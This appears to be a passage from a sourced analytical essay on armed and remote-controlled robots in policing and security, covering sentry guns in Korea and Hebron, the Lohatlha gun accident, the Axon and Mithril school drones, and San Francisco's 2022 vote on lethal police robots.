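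Police have used robots in other violent standoffs, however. In June 2018, police in the small town of Dixmont, Maine, surrounded the house of Michael Grendell, a 61-year-old man in a mental health crisis who had been firing at them. After about 20 hours, they used a robot to place an explosive charge. *Police blew up his house and shot him* (Bangor Daily News, 2019) reported that police had meant to knock down a wall so they could see him. Instead the house collapsed, leaving little but the roof. *The aftermath of Maine police exploding a man's house* (Bangor Daily News, 2018) described a dog, a kitten and then Grendell emerging from the dust. Police said he picked up a gun, and they shot him twice.

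He survived and pleaded no contest to charges of reckless conduct and criminal threatening. He also sued, alleging among other things that police had used too much explosive. The state settled for $400,000, the most that Maine law allowed. The settlement did not establish that the police had acted unlawfully, but the result was far from what they had planned. Hertel's worry in Dallas that nobody could be sure what a large charge would do indoors was sensible.

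In April 2020, Maine police used a smaller charge to blow the door off a house during another standoff. The man inside came out and fired a weapon, and police shot him dead. Har and Lauer found that the official report on his death covered only the gunfire. More than four years after the event in Dixmont, the state attorney general's office had not finished reviewing the tactics used there.

Officers fired the shots in both cases, so neither was a killing by robot. But each time, an explosion forced a confrontation that might otherwise have come later or not at all. A review that begins when the suspect raises a gun leaves out the decision that led to the confrontation. It has the same flaw as the inquiry the Supreme Court rejected in *Barnes v. Felix*, which considered only the two seconds before the shooting.

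The 2024 hotel standoff in Lubbock, Texas, came closer to what Cohn had wanted in Dallas. According to Counter-IED Report's *Lubbock Regional Bomb Squad used EOD Robot to end police standoff*, the gunman, Felix Delarosa, threw what looked like a sheet over the robot to stop it firing tear gas into his room. The operator shook the sheet off and fired the gas. Several minutes later Delarosa crawled out through a broken window, and the operator drove the robot on top of him. Police took him into custody after nearly two hours.

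Delarosa had fired at officers, so this could easily have ended in a fatal shooting, and it is the best example here of a robot helping police avoid one. Pinning him was still a risky improvisation. Bomb-disposal robots are heavy (Seattle's weighed 425 pounds and the one in Dallas 790), and an operator watching through a camera may not be able to tell whether the person underneath can breathe.

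## Automated guns at borders and checkpoints

In Dallas, police officers chose the target and drove the bomb to him. A sentry gun, a weapon on a fixed mount with software that finds people and can aim at them, can do more of this work without officers. Sentry guns are the real machines closest to ED-209, but mainly armies use them, and armies publish little about how they work. Much of the public evidence comes from manufacturers and the press.

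### South Korea's SGR-A1

The SGR-A1 sentry gun guards the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the 250-kilometre strip between South and North Korea. Samsung Techwin, then Samsung's defence subsidiary, developed it with Korea University and had prototypes by 2006. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) lists three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can spot a target two miles away by day and one mile away at night. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) explains that the software also has to distinguish people from animals and other objects.

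When the gun detects someone, it can challenge them aloud and ask for a password. If the person doesn't give the right answer in time, the options are to sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use a light machine gun with a range of 800 metres. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest* quotes sales literature that also offered a "lethal or non-lethal weapon", and the range on offer included an acoustic device whose tone makes intruders nauseous.

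The password simplifies the judgement because the software only has to check whether someone knows a word, not whether they are dangerous. But a South Korean soldier who was wounded, or who forgot the word in a panic, would fail the test just as an infiltrator would.

The gun can reportedly also recognise surrender, for example when someone drops a weapon and raises their hands. ED-209 lacked this ability. Human Rights Watch (2012) published a photograph of the robot in a test with a "surrendering enemy soldier", but a photograph can't show whether the software recognised the gesture, or how often it would miss one in fog or from a man with an injured arm. Judging its reliability would require an error rate from trials in which people surrendered in many different ways.

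The military writer James Dunnigan (2008), in *Humans 1, Technology 0*, reported that South Korea had halted plans to replace some of its human guards after a year-long test of sensors and armed robots. He wrote that the sensors were unreliable and failed to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. The army tried again in 2010 with a $330,000 unit, in what Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* described as a test for wider deployment. By 2015 several SGR-A1 sentry guns were reportedly in operation, but the number is secret.

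### Can the SGR-A1 fire without a human?

With a human in the loop, the SGR-A1 gun finds an intruder and waits for an operator's command to fire. Velez-Green thinks it can also work with a human "on the loop", meaning it selects a target and fires unless an operator stops it.

Velez-Green cites Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team and said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make the decision. This is weak evidence, since an engineer might say the same about a gun he had designed to need permission. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research explicitly attributes an autonomous function to the gun. Colin Allen, co-author of *Moral Machines*, also says in Discover's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* that guns in the DMZ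 "can target and fire without human decision". These are outside accounts, as are the many press reports that repeat the claim, some of which may have relied on the same early descriptions.

Samsung denied that the gun had an autonomous mode. The company told *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 a spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Velez-Green replies that Samsung could not have admitted to an autonomous mode because of the bad publicity. This is a reason to discount the denial, but it is not evidence that the mode exists. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, had no such reason to deny an autonomous mode. It also described the gun as firing only if a human grants the command, and called it a "precursor" to a fully autonomous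 weapon.

The army therefore probably keeps a human in the loop, but the guns may still have an automatic mode that it doesn't use. If that mode is little more than a software setting, which is possible, nobody could tell from outside whether a particular gun had it switched on.

Velez-Green defends letting the gun fire by itself. Several groups of attackers could overwhelm an operator who had to approve every shot, and a sniper could escape during the delay. Seoul is only 35 miles from the border, and he thinks a faster defence would deter North Korea from attacking. These are serious military reasons, but they apply poorly to police, who seldom face waves of attackers.

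The operator's power to interrupt is also a weak safeguard. The SGR-A1's machine gun can fire up to 1,000 rounds a minute, or about 17 in the second an operator might need to notice a mistake and react. Velez-Green accepts that the operator might not save the first innocent people the gun shot at. He relies on the off switch to prevent more deaths and on the DMZ to keep innocent people out of range.

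### Why a closed zone is easier than a street

According to Velez-Green, Samsung designed the SGR-A1 to treat everyone it detects in the DMZ as hostile. That rule would be absurd for a police robot, but it is less so in the DMZ, which is heavily fortified and has few civilians apart from the residents of one small South Korean village and escorted tourists. Most North Korean refugees avoid the zone by travelling through China, Laos and Thailand.

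Suppose 95 of every 100 people who enter a closed zone are enemy soldiers. Software that treats everyone there as an enemy will be right 95% of the time, and it only needs to distinguish people from deer. On a street where one person in 100,000 is about to attack somebody, the same software will be wrong about the other 99,999. It still detects people just as well, but its accuracy in the zone depended on a fence that kept almost everyone else out.

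A closed zone also makes perception easier. A fixed camera views the same ground every day, so any movement is worth checking. On a street, people come out of doorways, block one another from view and carry objects that are easily mistaken for something else. Dunnigan's account suggests that even a closed zone was too hard for the sensors of 2007 to monitor.

Velez-Green himself thinks a gun like this would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border, because most people who cross it illegally are not military threats. Even in the DMZ, a person who enters may not be a threat. In Dunnigan's account, the people the sensors missed included refugees, and a deserting soldier may enter the zone to surrender.

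Even a perfect fence would not be enough for police. Someone inside a closed power station at night is probably trespassing, but trespass, like the burglary Edward Garner was suspected of, is not in itself a threat to anyone's life. A fence also doesn't help a machine determine whether a person has understood an order or is trying to obey it.

### The gun at the Hebron checkpoint

In September 2022 the Israeli military installed a remote-controlled gun over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, a Palestinian city in the occupied West Bank. The Israeli company Smart Shooter made the gun. There had been protests and clashes on the street, but people also walked through it every day.

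Accounts differ on what the gun could fire. The Haaretz report, reproduced in AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, listed stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. Israel National News added that it would fire only the bullets during the pilot. According to ZNetwork's *Israel Using Palestinians as Lab Rats With AI Powered Gun at Checkpoint*, the army later said that the device could fire only sponge-tipped bullets. But that November, Associated Press' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* still reported that robotic guns in Hebron and above a crowded refugee camp could fire all three.

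The reports agree more closely on who controlled the gun. The software used AI to track targets, and soldiers operated the gun remotely. OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a system that "autonomously tracks and fires at targets". But that description comes from an AI-generated summary. The other accounts support only the tracking, and the army described a much less autonomous weapon.

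Tracking can still affect a soldier's decision. Suppose a soldier selects a man who is throwing stones and the software keeps the gun pointed at him. The software may aim better than the soldier would, which protects bystanders. But the gun will keep following the man after he has dropped the stones, so the soldier has to keep checking whether there is still a reason to fire.

The army said it was examining whether the system could use approved crowd-control methods. Israel says the technology saves both Israeli and Palestinian lives. This is plausible, since a soldier in a safe place has less reason to panic and the gun does not fire live rounds. Its rounds can still maim, however. *Israel Using Palestinians as Lab Rats With AI Powered Gun at Checkpoint*, on the campaigning website Progressive Hub, mentions Palestinians who lost eyes to sponge-tipped bullets and others who died.

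Issa Amro, a Hebron activist who founded the group Youth Against Settlements, said that hundreds of people passed the gun. "Any failure of this technology could impact many people," he said in The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians*. He also said he was afraid, each time he walked through, that it was pointing at him or at children. Critics accused Israel of testing the weapon on Palestinians so that it could sell it abroad as field-tested. The army called the installation a pilot, and the people passing through had no say in it.

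It is unclear whether the pilot led to permanent use or whether the gun is still there.

### Gaza's cranes and the moving line

*Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* (Mohanna and Bigot, June 2026) reported that residents were avoiding rooftops and limiting their movements in open areas because of surveillance cranes fitted with machine guns. "Automatic" may not mean that the guns fire without a human decision, because any machine gun is automatic in the sense that it keeps firing while someone holds the trigger. Remote control is a reasonable guess, since the Israeli military was already using remote-controlled guns in Gaza by 2022.

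Gaza also shows how civilians can end up inside a closed zone when its boundary moves. Israeli forces hold the territory behind a ceasefire boundary known as the yellow line, and the line moves. In July, *Israel's yellow line, a shifting edge of war pushing Gazans from home* (al-Mughrabi and Hajjaj, 2026) described yellow concrete blocks amid the rubble of Gaza City's Zeitoun district. Nearby, a resident, Assem Dawla, was loading mattresses onto a truck. He said evacuation orders and the advancing line had forced his family out of a shelter for the seventh or eighth time. When the line moves through a district where people live, there is no fence to keep them out, and a gun that presumed everyone there to be an intruder could fire on residents who simply hadn't left yet.

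The rules can also change. In June, field commanders told Green Shaulov (*Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*, 2026) that troops near the line now had orders to use arrest procedures instead of lethal fire. One called it the "start of a slippery slope". The military denied any change. An officer quoted in The Yeshiva World's *IDF Officers Warn of Dangerous Shift in Gaza Open-Fire Regulations* (2026) said an earlier briefing had covered "any adult crossing the Yellow Line". A gun on a crane cannot make arrests, so the gentler rule would be much harder to automate. The broader rule would be fairly easy to program, because the software would need only a person's position and approximate age.

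### Nine deaths in South Africa

A gun can also kill people when no human or machine has misjudged them. On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. The gun could operate under computer control, and people have cited the accident ever since as a case of a killer robot.

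In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that eight guns stood 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. The crews were using manual mode, in which they aim the gun and clamp the barrels in position. In electric mode, a computer would have kept the barrels within set boundaries. The gun at the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left, towards the other guns, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second.

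By contrast, the first press account, the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), described an officer risking her life to stop a gun that fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. If Lekota's timing is right, nobody could have stopped the gun by hand.

At first, some people suspected a software fault. Within a week Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, suggested a mechanical failure instead. "It is not a robot gone out of control," he said in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

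A military board of inquiry agreed in January 2008 that the cause was mechanical. It found that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Inspectors then found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had never told South Africa about it. The board recommended a redesign.

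The military and the police ruled out both software and human negligence. The broken part and the similar damage in other guns support the finding on software well, but the finding on negligence is more doubtful. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, argued in *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) that the gun must have lacked its end-stops, which keep it from turning beyond a set arc and cut its power at the limit of that arc. An opposition politician, Pieter Groenewald, asked similar questions about safety pins. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, Groenewald was still calling for the full report after Lekota had left office.

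Even after the inquiry, *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) attributed the deaths to "a possible software failure".

No software decided to shoot anyone at Lohatlha, so it is a poor example of the ED-209 problem. It is a better argument for physically limiting how far a motor can turn a gun. If Young was right, a simple stop would have saved nine people, whatever had gone wrong inside the mount. A similar stop could keep an armed police robot from pointing its gun at, say, a school next door. The robot's buyers would also need the manufacturer to tell them when a part failed elsewhere.

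## Pepper-spray and Taser drones for schools

Two American companies have proposed keeping armed drones inside schools, ready to attack a gunman before the police arrive. Almost everyone in a school is innocent, unlike in the DMZ, where a sentry gun that treats everyone as hostile makes some sense because few innocent people go there. Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced a school drone in 2022 and paused the work within days. Mithril Defense, a start-up in Austin, Texas, began installing its own in 2026.

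### Axon's Taser drone

Axon first planned the drone for police. In 2021 it told its AI Ethics Board, a panel of outside advisers, about Project ION, a Taser that could attach to a drone or robot. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023), in *Axon's Project ION*, explain why all the members took the idea seriously. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun from farther away instead. A Taser drone might save some of the more than 1,000 people American police shoot dead each year.

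The board spent a year designing the safest trial it could. A person would decide each time whether to fire the Taser, and nobody could give the drone a standing order, such as to fire at any suspect holding a gun. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it was lawful and within policy. The operator would have to be at the scene and, unless it was too dangerous, keep both the drone and the suspect in direct sight.

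In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even this trial. The majority doubted that the safeguards would work across some 18,000 police agencies, which vary greatly in quality and whose officers seldom face personal consequences for misconduct.

The board had also asked whether Tasers reduce violence, and a review paid for by Axon found only three studies that could help answer this. In Chicago, officers used force 10% more often after they got Tasers and did not fire their guns less often, though force declined once Axon changed its training. In a British study, force was 23% more frequent on shifts with Taser-carrying officers, who may have been more aggressive to begin with. Officers in Las Vegas used Tasers in place of more serious force, but only in a training exercise. The evidence is thin, but it somewhat supports the worry, also raised about Dallas, that police will use force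 more often if it becomes easier.

On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon (2022) announced that it was developing Taser drones to incapacitate mass shooters in less than 60 seconds. The drones would probably be stored behind covers in school ceilings. A remote operator would fly them using the school's cameras, and software would help aim. Axon expected a working prototype in 2023 and the full system in 2024.

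Rick Smith, the chief executive, had proposed three laws for such machines. A human operator must accept legal and moral responsibility for every decision that affects a person. Operators who are not in immediate danger must de-escalate whenever possible, use the least force necessary and never use deadly force. Agencies must publish their policies in advance and have a committee review a recording of every use of force. The laws recall Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but they bind the people who use the robots rather than the robots themselves. They are sensible rules about responsibility, but they do not help an operator identify the gunman in a crowded corridor.

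The board had never assessed the drones for use in schools, and several members thought the plan impractical. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser from working. The drones also had no obvious way through a closed door, though Axon later suggested cutting an opening in every door.

Nine board members resigned on 6 June. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) said the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the mass shooting problem and accused Axon of breaking its commitment to consult them. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) said the board had 13 members, but the board's own report lists 12, which matches the number of votes. Since only eight members had opposed the police trial, at least one who had supported it resigned over the school plan.

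Smith paused the project and called the school drone "an idea, not a product", but he did not give it up. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* found in 2023 that Axon was still exploring armed drones and had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, though it had not shipped a Taser drone. The board had worried that if Axon led the way, competitors would follow with fewer safeguards, but another company went ahead while Axon held back.

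### How Campus Guardian Angel works

Justin Marston and Bill King, a retired Navy SEAL, founded Mithril Defense in 2023. Marston had learned how soldiers in Ukraine were using cheap drones and thought that a less deadly version might have saved lives in Uvalde, where police waited more than an hour to enter the classroom. Mithril calls its system Campus Guardian Angel.

At least nine schools (three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado) were due to have pepper-spray drones by late July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). Florida had put $557,000 into its pilot and approved another $564,000 for the following year. Georgia's legislature approved about $550,000, according to Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026). Deltona High School, north of Orlando, was the first to install the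 system. It has 1,700 students and planned to have 39 drones. In August, LaGrone's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (2026) covered the start of the school year.

From Mithril's public statements, an activation should go like this:

1. A teacher or administrator presses a panic button or uses an app. An AI camera that detects a weapon can also start the process, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026).
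2. The alarm reaches a control room in Austin, where staff open a detailed 3D model of the school. Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters* describes a team of 11, four of them pilots. One of the others tracks the threat, a commander directs the pilots, and another team member picks camera views to share with the police.
3. Drones leave the nearest box in waves of three, ideally within five seconds of the alarm. They fly through the corridors at 30 to 50 miles an hour and should reach the attacker within 15 seconds.
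4. The drones sound a siren, and a pilot orders the person to drop the gun, lie down and surrender.
5. If the person doesn't surrender, the pilot uses pepper spray.
6. If that fails too, the pilot flies a drone into the person at 50 or 60 miles an hour.

In Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters*, Marston compared the last step to being hit with a baseball bat. The drones weigh four to six pounds, and a five-pound drone flying at 60 miles an hour has about six times the kinetic energy of a 95-mile-an-hour baseball pitch. A blow to the head could plausibly kill, so the drone is a less-lethal weapon at best.

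The company aims to weaken or incapacitate the attacker within 50 or 60 seconds of the alarm. If the drones arrive after 15 seconds, that leaves 35 to 45 seconds for the siren, the order, the spray and the ramming. A person who wants to surrender has to do so in that time, and a pilot has to notice. The Texas Tribune's *Photos* includes a drone's live video of a mock attacker surrendering in a company demonstration.

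Accounts differ on who may authorise force. The Washington Times (2025) reported in November that only a sworn school district officer could do so. The following April, DroneXL reported that Mithril's pilots reserved the right to act independently during an attack, although Marston said they would defer to the police in most cases. The company may have changed its policy, or the two reports may describe different contracts. A school needs to settle who can authorise force before it switches the system on. Waiting for an officer's approval adds a second judgement, as the ethics board's firing lock would have done, but it also takes up some of the time the system is meant to save.

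No school had used the drones in a real shooting when Blad wrote in May, and no such use has been reported since. In October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) still described the 15-second response as an aim.

### The argument from speed

Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that attackers do most of their shooting in the first two minutes. He estimates that police usually take five to eight minutes to arrive. If both figures are roughly right, even an excellent police force will usually arrive after most of the victims have been shot.

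Some of the best police responses support him. In *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*, Von Quednow describes the 2023 attack on the Covenant School in Nashville, where officers killed the attacker within three minutes of arriving, but after the attacker had killed three children and three adults. At a school near Denver in 2019, deputies arrived within two minutes, while the two attackers were still shooting, but one student died and eight others were injured.

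Using the drones against an actual attacker would also raise little legal or moral objection. Police may shoot someone who is firing at children, so they may certainly use pepper spray. The operators in Austin don't risk their lives, so they don't need courage to send a drone into the room. Even a drone that fails to stop the attacker could show the police where to go.

But the company measures its response times from the alarm, which comes after the first shot. Suppose a teacher presses the button 20 seconds after that shot and the drones meet all the company's target times. They reach the attacker at 35 seconds and stop the attack at 70 to 80 seconds, well within Marston's two minutes. If the alarm comes a minute later, the drones arrive at 95 seconds and stop the attack at 130 to 140, when most of the shooting is over. A confused or frightened teacher could therefore delay the response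 by more than a faster drone would shorten it.

The drones' other attraction is that they cost less than a security officer. Mithril charges about $8 per student per month, or $96 a year. A full-time officer costs an average of $220 per student, according to Marguerite Roza, a professor of education finance who spoke to The Washington Times. Roza estimated the drones at only $20, well below Mithril's own price. But an officer can also break up fights and get to know the students, and Marston himself says schools with drones will still need officers.

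### What the demonstrations have tested

Mithril had demonstrated the drones 25 times by March 2026. At Champion High School in Boerne, Texas, they flew through the corridors during the winter break, with police officers and actors in place of the students. In other demonstrations they sprayed mannequins and knocked over a punching dummy. These exercises show that skilled pilots can fly quickly indoors and hit a dummy, but not that they can hit an attacker who is running, shooting back or hiding in a crowd.

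Mithril has better evidence from an early school demonstration in which three special-forces shooters played the attackers. People who move and resist are a much harder test, and Marston said it became clear that waves of drones could "overwhelm even elite special forces guys". But as he describes it, the exercise tested whether drones could overpower known attackers, not whether pilots could pick out an unknown one among several hundred fleeing teenagers. Safety experts told Education Week (2026) that real attacks are much less predictable than staged ones.

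The drones cannot fly through closed doors. They carry lances that can break windows, but not if the school has strengthened the glass against bullets with ballistic film. In a lockdown, teachers shut their classroom doors, which protects the students but also confines the drones to the corridors. If an attacker gets into a classroom and shuts the door, the drones are stuck outside with the police. Something similar could have happened in Uvalde, the attack that inspired the system.

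Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their alarm buttons in an emergency, which makes it hard to locate a fast-moving attacker. Marston replied that his team can talk directly to the teachers who pressed them. That would help, but a teacher hiding behind a locked door may know only that the shots sounded close.

King plans four control rooms for Texas to handle emergencies at several schools at once. He said he could find no record of the state ever coming close to four simultaneous emergencies, but he seems to be counting only real attacks. Hoax calls to five schools on one morning would exceed the four rooms' capacity, and a few ordinary false alarms might too if thousands of schools had the system.

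#### Mistaken identity and false alarms

Curtis Lavarello, who leads a school safety consultancy, worries that a pilot might attack a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the gunman. A plainclothes officer running towards the shots with a pistol drawn looks much like an attacker on a small video image.

Mithril says that its pilots train with former special-forces soldiers and hostage-rescue experts, and that a drone is safer than a school officer with live ammunition. That comparison is fair when an officer would otherwise shoot, but it doesn't apply when nobody would otherwise use force, as in a false alarm. Mithril accepts that its drones might injure students by mistake. Its insurance covers up to $5 million for each bystander injured by a flash-bang or pepper round, which would compensate a family but not make the injury less likely.

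Speed makes false alarms more dangerous. At Kenwood High School, officials needed up to two minutes to decide that a crisp packet was not a gun. Drones that met their response-time targets would have reached Taki Allen after 15 seconds and could have incapacitated him before anyone cancelled the alert. On the other hand, a drone's camera might have given the pilot a clear view of the crisps. Launching a drone to look is a reasonable response to an uncertain alarm, but automation bias would be a particular danger because the pilot would already expect a gunman.

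The drones' role could also expand. Marston said they would not break up a schoolyard fight, but they could intervene if a student pulled a knife. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union predicts overuse when force becomes "something you can do remotely sitting in your IT room". He had made the same point about the Dallas robot.

#### Losing the signal

A pilot in Austin may be 1,000 miles from the school, whereas Axon's ethics board wanted the operator at the scene. In November 2025 Marston said the drones flew over "a secure channel on the internet". But Community Impact's *Boerne ISD hosts drone demonstration to respond to campus intruders* (2026) reports that two months later he said they used a non-internet peer network, separate from the school's Wi-Fi. A private network would be harder to hack or overload, but it could still fail inside a steel-framed building.

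A drone flying at 50 miles an hour covers 73 feet in a second, so if the picture reaches the pilot a quarter of a second late, the drone is already 18 feet ahead of where the pilot sees it. The drone also needs a safe default in case the connection drops while it is flying at someone's head. Stopping and hovering would probably protect a student, but it would also give a gunman an easy target.

Battery life limits each drone to 10 to 15 minutes of flight, but Deltona has 39 drones. If the pilots flew them three at a time, one group after another, they could keep drones in the air for more than two hours.

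#### What the pilots can measure

Florida plans to count violent incidents at its pilot schools, measure response times to threats and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. These measures will provide little evidence of whether the drones stop shooters, because school shootings are rare. Education Week had counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in 2026 by late May, a pace of roughly 30 a year among about 100,000 public schools. At that rate, nine average schools would see one shooting between them about every 370 years. Even at ten times the average risk, they would see one about every 37 years. Counting violent incidents will hardly help, since most will be fights, where the drones are not supposed to be used.

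The pilot programs could measure false alarms much sooner. Each false alarm would show how long the staff in Austin took to recognise it and whether a drone threatened anyone before they did. Unannounced drills with actors playing students, gunmen and plain-clothes officers would show how often the drone pilots chose the wrong person. Marston told Von Quednow that he would like a formal study in a peer-reviewed journal, and the company has applied for grants to evaluate the drones. States are paying for the system before anyone has done that study.

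### If seconds decide, why keep the pilot?

Mithril's drones are remote-controlled robots, because people fly them and decide whether to use force. But the argument for buying them is that a faster response saves lives, and each step a person performs adds seconds. A competitor could promise to arrive in ten seconds by letting software launch and steer the drones, and the 3D model of each school would already be a good map for the software.

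Smith and Marston have both compared their drones to fire sprinklers, which turn on without human approval. That works for sprinklers because heat is a reliable sign of fire and soaking a room by mistake does limited harm. A raised arm with something dark in the hand is a much less reliable sign of murder, and a drone set off by mistake could hit a child.

In his 2019 book *The End of Killing*, Smith imagined a future system in which software detects gunshots at a daycare centre and releases a drone within a second. The drone searches for muzzle flashes, and the police fire its Taser remotely, all within two seconds of the first shot. An officer still decides whether to fire, but with perhaps a second to look at an unfamiliar room and judge whether the software has found the right person, the officer could in practice do little except agree.

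Unreliable connections also encourage autonomy, because a drone that can finish its task alone doesn't fail when it loses contact with its pilot. In Ukraine, where Marston found his inspiration, flying without a constant live link has become fairly common, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The journal also describes a reported test in which drones had full authority to choose and kill targets. The claim comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the government has not confirmed it. Schools have no enemy army jamming the signal, but anyone whose drones kept losing contact in stairwells could use the same engineering fix.

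Speed is a much stronger argument for automating a drone's launch and steering than for automating the decision to attack. Automatic launch and steering could save several seconds, and a mistake would send a drone where nobody needs it, which is alarming but usually harmless if it flies slowly enough around people. Automating the decision to attack would save perhaps two or three more seconds, in which an attacker can fire several shots, but it would also remove the only person able to notice that the drone had the wrong target.

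The simplest rule for software would be to attack anyone holding a gun, the standing order that Axon's ethics board wanted to forbid. In a school, the first armed person a drone met might be the school's police officer on the way to stop the gunman, and the drone would attack the officer.

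## San Francisco's vote and the laws on armed police robots

In the United States, states and cities mostly decide whether police may arm a robot, and most have never ruled on it. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 to let police kill people with robots in extreme situations. A week later, on 6 December, it banned the practice.

### How the question reached the supervisors

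The vote took place because AB 481, a 2021 California law, requires police to list their military-type equipment and get an elected body to approve a public policy on its use. This equipment includes remotely piloted ground robots and drones. The elected body is supposed to approve it only if no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe.

San Francisco's police submitted their draft in May 2022. It went through 11 public hearings before final approval that December, according to slides that the San Francisco Police Department (2023) prepared for the city's Police Commission. The department already owned its robots and was not asking to buy anything. According to Law Officer, it had never used a robot to deliver lethal explosives.

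Aaron Peskin, one of the supervisors reviewing the draft, added a sentence that barred robots from using force against any person. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the police crossed it out and wrote their own. Their version let robots use deadly force only when the risk to someone's life "is imminent and outweighs any other force option available to SFPD", as the EFF quoted it. The test is odd because it weighs a risk against an option. It presumably meant that no other option would work, but a policy on killing people should be explicit about that.

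The police planned to use explosives but said they would not put guns on the robots. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots 22-172*, a robot could carry a charge to break into a building and "incapacitate or disorient" a dangerous person inside. The department classed the charge as intermediate force, or as a higher level if it seriously injured or killed someone. An officer therefore could not be certain beforehand which level of force a charge would be.

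The supervisors made two amendments before the first vote. One, according to minutes quoted by Government Fleet, let only three people authorise deadly force by robot: the police chief, the assistant chief of operations and the deputy chief of special operations. Hillary Ronen also wanted to make police exhaust non-lethal options first, but the supervisors passed a weaker amendment from Peskin instead. It allowed police to use a robot to kill if they had tried other tactics or had concluded that the alternatives would not subdue the threat, according to *San Francisco to Allow Police to Use Robots with Lethal Force*.

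The Dallas case shows the difference between the two most clearly. The Dallas chief approved the bomb, and the SWAT team had considered and rejected tear gas, a rifle and other options. Peskin's wording would probably have allowed the killing, while Ronen's probably would not have, at least until the police had tried the gas.

#### Oakland's shotgun robot

Oakland's police had raised a similar idea that autumn. Bomb squad robots can carry a disrupter, which breaks apart a suspected bomb, usually by firing water or a blank cartridge at it. The Intercept reported that the Oakland police wanted to keep the option of loading theirs with live shotgun rounds for use against a person. According to the EFF, the department dropped the plan within a week of the public outcry. The proposal required little more than different ammunition, so a law that defines armed robots as those fitted with guns could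 easily miss one.

### The case for and against the policy

The police chief, William Scott, called robots a last resort and said that mass violence was becoming more common. "We need the option to be able to save lives," he said in a statement quoted by Law Officer. This is a reasonable argument for having some plan for an attacker like Micah Johnson, but a weaker one for this plan, since nobody had shown that San Francisco's police had ever faced a siege that only a bomb could end.

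Brian Cox, a deputy public defender, accused the department of fear-mongering and warned that "Tools beg to be used." The EFF made a similar prediction, noting that the policy allowed police to bring robots to arrests, searches under warrant and "critical incidents", which might include protests. The policy's sentence on deadly force was narrower than that list, so police could not lawfully have used an armed robot to attack the crowd at a protest. But police would have found it much easier to use a bomb they had brought along than one they had to assemble during a siege, as the Dallas team did.

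Experience since Dallas partly supports the other side. In *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022), Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, said that companies had built specialised explosives for ending standoffs but police departments had not wanted them. Permission alone may not lead to many killings, but it could still lead to a few bad ones, and the Policing Project, a group that works on police accountability, lists reasons to expect them. A weapon could misfire, an outsider could hack the robot, or officers could become more willing to use force against someone they see on a screen.

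The Policing Project also makes an argument for regulation that should appeal to supporters of armed robots. If police arm robots without rules and someone gets hurt, departments could lose their unarmed robots in the backlash too, including the ones they use for search and rescue.

### The reversal

A city ordinance needs two votes, and the second is usually a formality, but this time protests and worldwide news coverage came between them. The supervisors then banned police from using robots for deadly force and sent the question back to committee, which left them free to allow it later. The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2022) that the vote was unanimous, while the EFF reported it as 8 to 3. They may have been counting different motions.

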